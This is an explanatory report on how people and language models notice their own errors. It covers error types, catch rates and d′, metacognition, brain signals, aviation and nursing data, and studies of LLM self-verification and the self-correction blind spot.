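# How well people and AI systems notice their own errors, and what a second check adds to high-stakes decisions

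## What noticing an error means and how it is measured

Error detection is the recognition that an action, answer or decision has gone wrong. The person who made the error may notice it, a colleague may notice it, or an alarm may signal it. Psychologists study people's awareness of their own errors as part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor one's own thinking. Safety engineers have mostly assumed that people miss some of their own errors, which is why hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants and banks have a second person check some of their most consequential work. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now both produce work that needs checking and check the work of others.

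People often confuse three quantities: how often someone makes errors, how often that person notices them, and how often somebody else does. A careful bookkeeper may make very few errors but notice almost none of them. In this report, self-detection means noticing one's own error without a hint from anyone else.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that misses its goal for reasons other than chance. A performance can also be poor even when luck produces a good result, as when a golfer's sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells the episode that started his work on the subject. In the early 1970s, Reason was making tea when the cat began howling for food. He opened a tin and spooned the cat food into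 the teapot.

That was a slip, a right plan carried out wrongly. A lapse is a forgotten step, such as filling the kettle and never switching it on. A mistake is a wrong plan or judgement, such as washing a wool jumper at 60 degrees because you believe wool needs the heat. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, associates slips and lapses with familiar tasks that highly trained people do without much thought, and warns that training cannot eliminate these errors. Mistakes tend to come from new situations or poor training, when people fall back on a rule they remember from a similar situation. Deliberate rule-breaking is a separate category, which safety specialists call a violation.

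Some types of error are easier to notice than others. People usually detect an error after acting, by comparing feedback about what happened with the result they expected, according to *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998). A slip such as putting cat food in a teapot fails that comparison at once. A lapse often produces no event to compare. A mistake can pass the comparison because the action matches the plan, and the plan itself is wrong. Reason adds that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them after they are discovered.

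### What a language model is

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally. The text before a token, known as the context, includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. When a user asks a model to check its answer, the context includes that answer, usually next to the reasoning that led to it.

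Many current models have also been trained to write out their reasoning at length before giving an answer. Such a model may spot and fix an error in its reasoning, so the user never sees it in the answer. Researchers call it self-correction when a model revises its own answer without outside feedback.

### Detecting, locating, correcting, acting

Noticing that something is wrong still leaves someone to find the error, work out what should be there instead, and then act, for example by withdrawing a prescription, stopping a payment or calling off a landing. Each of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

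Experiments on language models separate the steps most clearly, because a researcher can supply one step and test the next. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models of that time struggled to find errors in reasoning unaided, but their results improved when they were told exactly where the error was. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) instead gave each model its own guess at the location. For two of the three models tested, the share of errors corrected fell by about half, which suggests that a wrong location can be worse than none.

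A model can even correct errors without detecting them. In Li's test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now superseded model, recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet fixed 29% when told to verify the solution and correct any errors. GPT-3.5, also long superseded, recognised 82% and fixed 27%. This is probably because a model asked to correct its work partly solves the problem again, and sometimes gets it right whether or not it has identified the fault. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but they are a good reason not to treat a correction rate as a measure of noticing.

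People's error handling has separate parts too. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, reviewed laboratory experiments on fast actions under time pressure and distinguished between mechanisms for detecting an error, inhibiting it, correcting it and adjusting behaviour afterwards.

Acting on a noticed error gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks automatic. A common pitfall in safety planning, according to HSE, is to assume that an operator will notice a problem and immediately do the right thing. Rank is one obstacle. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior colleague has prepared. A patient can therefore receive the wrong dose even when a nurse has noticed the error.

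### Catch rate, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a checker goes through 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and flags 16 of them as errors.

| | Flagged as wrong | Passed as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right answers | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of errors that the checker finds, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. A false alarm is a right answer flagged as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is 4 of 80, or 5%. Overall accuracy is a poor summary of this performance. The checker judges 88 of the 100 answers correctly, but a checker who approved every answer unread would still get 80 right.

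The catch rate alone is no better, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging every answer. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a checker tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily the checker objects, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In this theory, each answer gives the checker some impression of wrongness. The impression is stronger on average for wrong answers, but the two groups overlap. The checker objects whenever the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The checker can catch more errors with fewer false alarms only if the two groups overlap less.

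Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their standard deviation:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is zero for 50%, positive above that and negative below. For the checker in the table, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. A checker who flagged answers by tossing a coin would have a d′ of zero.

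This checker is also rather reluctant to object. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, its catch rate would be about 83% and its false-alarm rate about 17%, so it would find roughly 17 of the 20 errors but flag 14 right answers instead of 4. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless objection.

Confusing sensitivity with readiness to object leads to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in their readiness to object. Remedies designed for that change would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining instead. Radiologists were once puzzled that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason turned out to be that they used different criteria. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images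 with a low threshold for calling one positive, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. In the table, 12 of the 16 flags are justified. If the same checker reviewed 1,000 answers of which only 10 were wrong, it would raise about 6 justified flags and 50 false alarms. People may well stop listening when only about one flag in nine is justified, which is a practical difficulty for checks in work where errors are already rare.

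Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which answers were wrong, including the errors nobody noticed at the time, so incident reports are not enough. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study that estimated, from direct observation of nurses, about 51,000 medication errors in a year, while the hospital had only 36 reports on file.

### Confidence in one's own answers

Noticing an error is often a matter of degree. People may feel less sure of an answer without declaring it wrong, so researchers ask for a confidence rating with each answer and check the ratings against the accuracy of the answers. With language models, they can ask for confidence as a percentage or compute a figure from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe both methods in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

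Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a well-calibrated person or model reports 75% confidence on a set of answers, three quarters of those answers are right. Calibration differs from the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of someone who gets 60% of a quiz right, with 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. She is poorly calibrated, since her average confidence is 86%, but rechecking the answers she rated below 85% would find every error. Someone else with the same score who said "60%" each time would be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings would be useless for finding errors.

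The ability to discriminate is the more useful of the two for deciding which answers need a second look, but it is harder to measure. The formula for d′ assumes that the impressions from right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau explain that this assumption is usually acceptable when people judge things in the outside world but fails when they judge their own answers. One alternative is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. Another is meta-d′, which measures how much usable evidence the confidence ratings reflect, on the same scale as the task's d′. If meta-d′ is 70% of d′, the person has lost 30% of the evidence behind the answers by the time they rate their confidence. Researchers now apply these measures to language models as well, although the survey *Metacognition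 in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the results can depend on how researchers elicit the confidence.

Task difficulty also complicates any comparison between people and machines, because self-knowledge looks better on easy tasks. Even a very self-aware person who guesses every answer cannot know which guesses were lucky. Ratios such as meta-d′ to d′ are meant to remove this effect. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large sets of human data, found many strong dependencies on task performance, and concluded that no measure was perfect. If a model gets 5% of questions wrong and a person gets 20% wrong, a difference in their self-detection scores may partly reflect how hard each found the questions.

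### Errors that remain

A worker who catches a larger share of their errors can still leave more of them in place. Suppose one worker errs on 5% of cases and catches 50% of those errors, which leaves 2.5% of cases wrong. A second worker errs on 20% of cases and catches 80% of the errors, which leaves 4% wrong. The second worker would have to catch 87.5% of their errors to match the first.

This arithmetic holds only if every error caught is corrected and false alarms do no harm, and neither is safe to assume. Suppose that, for the 100 answers in the table, the person responsible corrects 9 of the 12 errors caught but spoils one of the 4 right answers flagged by mistake. The 8 missed errors, 3 failed corrections and 1 new error add up to 12 wrong answers. The check has therefore cut the errors from 20 to 12, rather than to the 8 suggested by the catch rate alone.

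### Kinds of second check

In a second-person check, also called the four-eyes principle, someone other than the doer examines an action or decision. A two-person rule is stricter, because the action cannot go ahead unless two authorised people take part. One example is a security control from the US standards body NIST, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, in which the system blocks certain commands until two authorised people approve them. NIST says the control is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, and suggests rotating the duty so that pairs are less able to collude.

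A rule that requires a second person's approval to prevent sabotage may do little against honest error, because the second person can approve without looking. NIST's glossary definition of *two-person control*, which concerns guarding sensitive material, also requires each person to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures.

How much the second person knows beforehand also matters. In an independent check, a second nurse works out the dose from the patient's chart without knowing the first nurse's result, and then the two compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "Five milligrams, can you check that?" The second nurse has an answer in mind before starting and is more likely to repeat the first nurse's error. Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes the other's more likely. An AI model's check is likewise independent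 if the model solves the problem before seeing the proposed answer, and primed if it receives that answer along with the question.

Hospital records seldom show which kind of check took place. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses' routine double-checks range from independent verification to primed confirmation, and that studies often count a check as done because someone documented it.

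## How people notice their own mistakes

People can sometimes notice an error before it leads to a bad result by comparing what they are doing with what they intended. Someone who wants coffee but absent-mindedly starts making tea may notice while reaching for the teapot. If their mind is elsewhere, they may notice only at the first sip, when they taste tea instead of the coffee they expected.

An onlooker would probably miss this slip, since making tea is reasonable. Usually only the person acting can detect a slip of this kind, according to *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005). In a mistake, however, the action matches the plan, so people depend on a bad result, a physical obstacle or another person to reveal it.

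The psychologist Sellen asked 75 people to record their errors during the day and how they discovered each one. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) describes nearly 600 errors. In Alexander's breakdown, people noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. In another 7.6% of cases, something physically stopped them, as when a wrong key will not turn. Other people pointed out only 15.6% of the errors. The rest were lapses, which people mostly discovered by remembering or through a chance reminder.

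These figures describe how people discover errors. They cannot show what share of their errors people catch, because a diary can include only the errors its writer eventually learned about.

### Corrections within a fraction of a second

The fastest self-corrections happen in simple tasks under time pressure. Rabbitt (1966) timed people as they made a continuous series of choices among four or ten possible responses. They corrected errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. They were probably already preparing the right response when they pressed the wrong key, since starting the decision again would likely have taken longer.

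A study of skilled typists shows that a person can react to an error and still fail to recognise it. Science News reported in *The fingers don't lie* that Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump of Vanderbilt University tested people who typed more than 40 words a minute. The word processor they used inserted errors that the typists had not made and silently corrected some that they had.

The typists tended to believe the screen, blaming themselves for errors the program had inserted and thinking they had correctly typed the words it had repaired. Their fingers still paused slightly longer than usual after the real errors, according to Scientific American's *Fingers Know When You Type Wrong*. Whether these typists seem to notice their errors therefore depends on whether a researcher measures their typing speed or asks them.

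### Two brain signals after an error

Electrodes on the scalp show a similar division between two signals. The first, the error-related negativity or ERN, peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response and seems to come from the medial frontal cortex, according to *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*. Researchers still disagree about whether it reflects a conflict between competing responses or a result worse than the brain had predicted. The second, the error positivity or Pe, appears further back on the head about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error.

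The Pe indicates whether people know they have made an error more reliably than the ERN does. It is usually larger after reported errors than after unreported ones. Evidence on the ERN is mixed. The review *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* describes an influential experiment in which the ERN was equally large whether or not people noticed the error. Other experiments have found a larger ERN after noticed errors.

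People correct some errors that they probably never notice. In fast tasks, the muscle for the wrong response sometimes contracts, but too weakly to press the key, and the person then gives the right response. Blavier and colleagues report that in several studies these partial errors were ten times as common as completed ones. Partial errors produce a clear ERN but no Pe, which suggests that they remain largely undetected, according to *Detecting and correcting partial errors*.

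*Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can also notice an error without the early signal. Participants saw a row of seven letters and had to press one of three keys according to the middle letter, ignoring the letters on either side, which always belonged to a different key. After each response, they pressed another key to say whether they had been right or wrong, or were unsure.

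In a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter from the start. Participants could not know the right answer in these trials, but they knew that responding to the side letters was always wrong. They identified 81.6% of those responses as errors. When they guessed one of the other keys, they said they were unsure 93% of the time. The errors they identified produced a Pe but no measurable ERN.

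This is good evidence that people can notice an error without the early brain signal called the ERN. But the absence of an ERN depended partly on which correct trials the researchers used for comparison, and the test for a different pattern in the two signals narrowly missed statistical significance. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* also supports this conclusion. It found that patients with damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex, in the medial frontal region, could still report their errors.

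Dumsky and colleagues also provide a benchmark for how well people notice their own errors on an easy task. When the middle letter was visible, participants caught 85% of their errors and wrongly flagged only 0.53% of their correct responses. This gives a d′ of about 3.6, nearly twice that of the checker in the earlier table. These figures cover only 21 of the 33 participants, because the researchers excluded the 12 who had caught fewer than 40% of the detectable errors when the middle letter was hidden.

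### Disagreeing with one's own choice

It is not obvious how anyone can detect their own error without new information. Suppose a person watches moving dots and answers "left" because they judge that the evidence favours it. If they consult the same evidence again, it will still favour "left". They may have little confidence in the answer, but they cannot conclude that "right" was more likely.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call this a first-order model, because one internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. With two possible answers, confidence in such a model cannot fall below 50%. Their alternative is a second-order model, in which the choice depends on one signal and the evaluation on another. The two signals may overlap, but each contains some noise of its own. To judge the choice, the person combines the second signal with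 the fact that they chose as they did, much as they would when judging someone else's answer:

confidence = P(the choice is right | the second signal and the choice made)

Suppose dots moving right produce signals that average +1, dots moving left produce signals that average −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A person who answers "right" whenever the first signal is above zero will be correct 84% of the time. On one trial the dots move right, but noise pushes the first signal below zero and the person answers "left". The second signal, which has independent noise, is then +1.5.

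A second signal of +1.5 is about 20 times as likely if the dots are moving right as if they are moving left. But the person answered "left", and since they are correct 84% of the time, that answer favours "left" by about 5.3 to 1. Dividing 20 by 5.3 gives odds of nearly 4 to 1 in favour of "right". The person's confidence in "left" is therefore only about 21%, and they notice the error. If the second signal had been +0.5, the odds would still have favoured "left" and they would not have noticed the error.

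Under these assumptions, a person who reports an error whenever their confidence falls below 50% catches about 57% of their errors, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The catch rate depends heavily on the two signals being different. It falls to about 19% at a correlation of 0.8, even though each signal is as accurate as before, and to zero at a correlation of 1, because the second signal then repeats the first. Fleming and Daw's simulations show the same decline, and in them the catch rate also falls as the second signal becomes noisier. A language model that rereads its own answer may have the same problem.

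Error detection alone does not prove that people work this way, because they could also change their minds if a single stream of evidence kept arriving after the choice. Fleming and Daw treat that possibility as a special case of their model. Their model more distinctively predicts that making a choice should help people judge whether they are right, because the choice gives them information about the first signal.

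Some experiments support this prediction. In one that Fleming and Daw describe, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who answered before rating their confidence were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who gave the rating first. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* also found better self-evaluation in two experiments when people had information about their own action. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a choice, but only one of those two experiments showed this. Fleming and Daw do not claim that every confidence judgement works this way.

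### How many errors people catch

Allwood (1984) had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistical problems. They detected 69% of their errors overall. They caught 87% of execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52% of errors in choosing a method.

In Alexander's account of the study, people noticed 64% of the execution errors suddenly, without searching for them, and another 22% after becoming suspicious of a strange result. They noticed only 23% of the method errors suddenly and 26% through suspicion. Routine checks, made without any suspicion, found just 2% of the execution errors and 5% of the method errors. Routinely checking one's work may therefore add little if it leads to the same reasoning again.

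Rizzo and colleagues (1987) gave 16 people problems to solve with a computer database. The participants made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 of them, or 86%. The researchers distinguished rule-based mistakes, in which someone applies a familiar rule where it does not fit, from knowledge-based mistakes, in which someone reasons wrongly about an unfamiliar problem. The catch rates below are calculated from the shares of undetected errors that Alexander reports.

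| Type of error | Caught in the first condition | Caught in the second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | 84% | 95% |
| Rule-based mistakes | 86% | 94% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes | 82% | 68% |

The usual claim that people catch slips but miss mistakes hardly fits the first condition, and it fits the second only for knowledge-based mistakes. The consistent difference was in how people found the errors. They tended to recognise slips directly, while they more often discovered knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd. The database may have helped by returning results quickly enough for people to notice even a wrong plan.

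In Barker's 1962 hospital study, by contrast, nine nurses made 93 medication errors under observation and, according to Alexander, noticed none of them. The earlier comparison between observed errors and incident reports comes from the same study. More than a third of the nurses' errors were omitted doses, and others involved wrong amounts, extra doses or drugs that no doctor had ordered for that patient.

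The nurses had little to check their actions against. They worked from medication cards without going back to the doctor's original order, so they could follow a card correctly and not notice that it was wrong. When a patient suffered complications, staff could blame the illness or a drug reaction. Nurses might also have noticed errors and kept quiet, so the self-detection rate of zero may be too low. Even so, the contrast with the laboratory shows that a catch rate measured on one task does little to predict the rate on another.

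### Errors in the cockpit

Aviation data cover many more errors, but they are harder to interpret. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit during a normal flight and records the crew's errors and how they respond. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) analyses 4,532 of these observations from 25 airlines. Observers recorded 13,675 errors, about three per flight, and crews did not notice or did not respond to about 45% of them.

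That figure includes both errors that crews never noticed and errors they noticed but left alone, so it is not a miss rate. A pilot who notices that a colleague has skipped a routine callout may reasonably let it pass. The archive also counts deliberate departures from procedure as errors, and the pilot responsible already knows about those. About 25% of all errors led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state. At least a fifth of all errors must therefore have gone unanswered without leading to either outcome.

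The archive treats the crew as a unit, so the remaining 55% may include errors that one pilot made and the other caught, and it is not a self-detection rate either. Thomas and Petrilli (2004), in *Error Management Training*, cite observational studies in which up to half of crew errors went undetected. Experienced captains they interviewed thought it important to expect errors and to act on a feeling that something was wrong, even before they knew what it was.

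Alexander reviewed 1,091 incident reports that pilots on commercial passenger flights had filed with a confidential US reporting system, and analysed 245 that described a specific crew error and how it came to light. Where she could identify who had detected the error, air traffic controllers had caught 52.7% of the errors, the pilot who made the error 24%, the other pilot 18.8%, and other ground staff the rest.

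Controllers caught 60.5% of slips, 51.8% of lapses and 55.6% of mistakes, and the differences between the types were not statistically significant. Pilots in these reports caught 14% of their own slips and 26% of their own lapses, although Alexander had expected them to catch slips more often. When crews discovered a lapse, they most often did so through a routine check.

Much of this pattern probably reflects which errors pilots report. Reporting a violation can protect pilots from penalties, so they have a strong reason to do it when a controller has seen the violation. If a pilot enters the wrong altitude and corrects it a second later, there is usually nothing to report. Only 20% of the errors in the sample were slips, which is consistent with pilots catching many of them early. Alexander's figures show who catches errors that last long enough to cause trouble, rather than how many errors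 pilots catch overall.

### Proofreading one's own text

Writers often say that their own text is harder to proofread than someone else's, because they see what they meant to write. The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests.

Students who proofread essays they had written 20 minutes earlier found fewer errors than they found in unfamiliar essays by other students. But familiarity could also help, as students got better at finding the errors in another student's essay after first reading an error-free version of it. A repeat of the experiment with a two-week gap suggested that students missed more errors in their own essays because they were extremely familiar with them, rather than because they had written them.

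Later experiments that tracked students' eye movements cast more doubt on the effect. The first found no disadvantage for one's own text. In the second, students studied their text to make it especially familiar, and the disadvantage was weak and not statistically significant. These results do not rule out a small effect, but they give little reason to assume a large one. Students who spent longer proofreading found more errors, so taking more time may help a writer as much as having someone else look over the text quickly.

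Students also missed wrong words, such as "form" in place of "from", more often than misspellings. A misspelling looks wrong by itself, but a wrong word is spelled correctly, so the reader has to compare it with the meaning of the sentence.

### Why wrong judgements persist

People can recognize an error from the outcome of an action only if they expect a particular result, can see the actual result, pay attention to it and connect any surprise with what they did. Blavier and colleagues take these conditions from Sellen's work. Typing meets all of them, because the typist knows which letter should appear and sees it almost immediately. A doctor who chooses the wrong diagnosis may have only a vague expectation of how the patient will respond. The response may take days, and a poor one has many possible explanations.

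People can also accept a theory when the evidence only partly matches it. Van Eekhout and Rouse (1981) had 36 marine engineering officers handle equipment failures in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. In about a quarter of their 86 errors, the officers misidentified the failure, and in another 13% they formed a theory before observing the system fully. Alexander thinks the results suggest that operators sometimes stop looking once the available evidence supports their view, without checking for evidence against it.

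People's confidence may affect whether they notice a mistake more than the difficulty of the problem does. In Alexander's reports, pilots detected 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. The numbers are small, and earlier research had suggested that errors in reasoning about new problems were the hardest to notice. Alexander's explanation is that pilots facing an unfamiliar problem feel uncertain and look for signs that their solution has worked, while pilots applying a well-established rule feel sure of it and have less reason to check.

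Sometimes the person who made an error lacks the information needed to detect it. A pilot who mishears an instruction and flies to the wrong altitude will see that the altitude matches what they thought they heard. The controller can notice the error because they know both the intended altitude and the actual one.

Control-room operators seem to have trouble noticing their own misdiagnoses. Blavier and colleagues cite Woods's 1984 study of nuclear plant operators, which found that operators easily detected errors of execution but needed an outsider to identify errors of diagnosis. They attribute this to operators becoming fixed on their first account of what is wrong and interpreting later events through it. They give no figures from the study, so the evidence supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

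An outsider has no such commitment, but a fresh view alone may not be enough. Blavier and colleagues also cite research by Doireau and colleagues (1997), in which outsiders detected about 30% of errors. They did better when they were experts in the field, when the error was a mistake rather than a slip, and when they could detect it as it happened.

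## How language models notice their own mistakes

Researchers often set a language model to write the most probable token at every step, so its answer is roughly the one to which it gave the highest probability. It is hard to see how the model could find an error when asked whether that answer is correct, since the probabilities that produced the answer would favour it again.

The same puzzle arises with people, and one proposed solution is that a second, partly separate signal evaluates the choice. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in language models. Nathaniel Daw co-wrote both this paper and the theory about people. Kumaran and colleagues compare the signal that produces an answer to recall, and the one that evaluates it to recognition. Someone who cannot recall an actor's name may still know that a friend's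 suggestion is wrong. A model likewise has to retrieve an answer to write it, but once the answer is complete, it can process the question and answer together and assess how well they fit.

### A signal just after the answer

The main experiment gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. It had four steps:

1. Gemma gave a short answer without any reasoning.
2. It stated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
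3. The researchers showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no.
4. They showed it the question, the answer and its verdict, and asked what it now believed the right answer to be.

Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at first. It endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its catch rate was 32% and its false-alarm rate was 2%.

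Much of this low catch rate comes from Gemma's high threshold for flagging an answer as wrong. Its d′ was 1.67, close to the 1.9 of the checker in the earlier table. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, it would catch about 80% of its errors but also flag about 20% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, it would correctly flag about 20 errors and raise about 15 false alarms.

On the second attempt, Gemma's accuracy rose to 79.2%. Random sampling cannot explain the improvement, because the model always output its most probable token. But the first prompt banned reasoning and the second answers often contained some, so part of the gain may come from the reasoning.

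Gemma also changed some wrong answers that it had not flagged as wrong. It changed 97% of the errors it had flagged and 27% of the errors it had just endorsed. It had endorsed so many errors that these made up more than a third of the wrong answers it changed. The new answer was right about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the old one.

To find out what Gemma's verdicts depended on, the researchers looked only at its wrong answers. Given one error that Gemma flagged and one that it missed, someone using the probabilities Gemma gave to the words of its answers would identify the flagged error 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. Someone using Gemma's stated confidence would be right 74% of the time. The verdicts therefore reflected something other than the probabilities that had produced the answers.

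The researchers found a likely source at the line break just after the answer. At each token, a model's layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. These can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request to check that follows. A simple classifier using those activations could distinguish flagged errors from missed ones 89% of the time, so most of the information behind the verdict was present before the request to check appeared.

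A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened on Gemma's activations. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the activations representing each answer with averages from other questions. Gemma could then no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. When they restored the original activations only at the line break, in one middle layer, d′ recovered to 0.89. Restoring the next token's activations had no effect, although a classifier could read the information there too.

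The signal at the line break can therefore support most of Gemma's error detection, but removing that signal alone had almost no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. In some layers, removing both signals impaired error detection more than removing the last token's signal alone.

The line-break signal also weakly predicted which errors Gemma could fix. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the signal ranked a successful change above an unsuccessful one 61% of the time, compared with 52% for stated confidence.

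The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same general pattern, with a d′ of 1.63. Both models are modest by 2026 standards, and the main test involved short factual answers. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may use the same signal when they stop and backtrack, but they did not test this.

Gemma was much better at rejecting another model's wrong answers than its own. The researchers had the other model invent wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and presented them to Gemma as a candidate's. Gemma's d′ was 2.57 for the most plausible of these and 5.08 for answers from an unrelated subject. Gemma's own errors are the wrong answers it found most probable, so they are harder for it to reject than almost any invented alternative. The difference therefore does not show that Gemma was lenient towards its own work.

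### The same error in the user's message

A fairer comparison keeps the error the same and changes only who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed an error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

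Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

On school mathematics problems with planted errors, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the right final answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in success between the two, is about 33% (1 − 65.5/97.4). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, succeeded 65.2% and 1.9% of the time, a blind spot of 97%.

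The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that either weren't trained in long reasoning or had it switched off. The tests ranged from trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, to harder mathematics problems with errors taken from solutions that models had written. Four models tested on logic puzzles and on keeping track of shuffled objects had a similar average, 62.8%.

A lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the same model could correct the same error when it appeared in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school mathematics problems, it raised the average success rate from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% achieved when the error was in the user's message.

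The word "Wait" suggests that an answer contains an error, without identifying it. Every answer in these tests did contain an error, so the suggestion was always correct. Someone using a model does not know which answers are wrong, and these results do not show how many right answers the model would change to wrong ones after the same prompt.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the text used to train chatbots. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". The typical example contained none in five ordinary training collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of text written by reasoning models.

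Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of reconsidering. The 76.0% slightly overstates the improvement, because the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which narrows the gap. On the school mathematics problems, its success rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message.

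Experiments on the activations of two small models suggest that an error's position in the conversation matters in itself. Tsui measured how the activations differed when an error was in the model's reply rather than in the user's message, then shifted them towards the pattern for the user's message. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised success on the school mathematics problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" barely changed the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

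### Errors the model really made

Many of the planted errors were blunders that the model would have been unlikely to make itself. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected on mathematics and factual questions, and presented each error to the model that had made it as part of the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

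In those cases the model could have corrected the error but didn't. In the rest, it may have lacked the necessary knowledge or still failed to use it, so Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of errors the model could have corrected. Although the figures come from groups of only 76 to 274 errors, they suggest that presenting a small model's work as someone else's will leave most of its errors in place. The 64.5% figure measures how models handle planted errors, so it is weak evidence of how often they miss errors in everyday use.

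In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered five collections of questions about medical images, such as which abnormality a scan shows or which side it is on. Each model then judged its answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Models that readily accept wrong answers from any source could also produce that figure, so the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. They adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were to all the models. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it had produced the answer itself.

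Odds ratios can sound larger than the differences they describe. Suppose a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepts about 78% of its own comparable errors, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean about 93%.

The model probably misread the image in the same way again. Bias toward its own work is an unlikely explanation, because the model was not told whose answer it was judging. When the researchers asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. Even when the first answer is hidden, then, a check by the same model can repeat the error. This is one argument for review by a different model.

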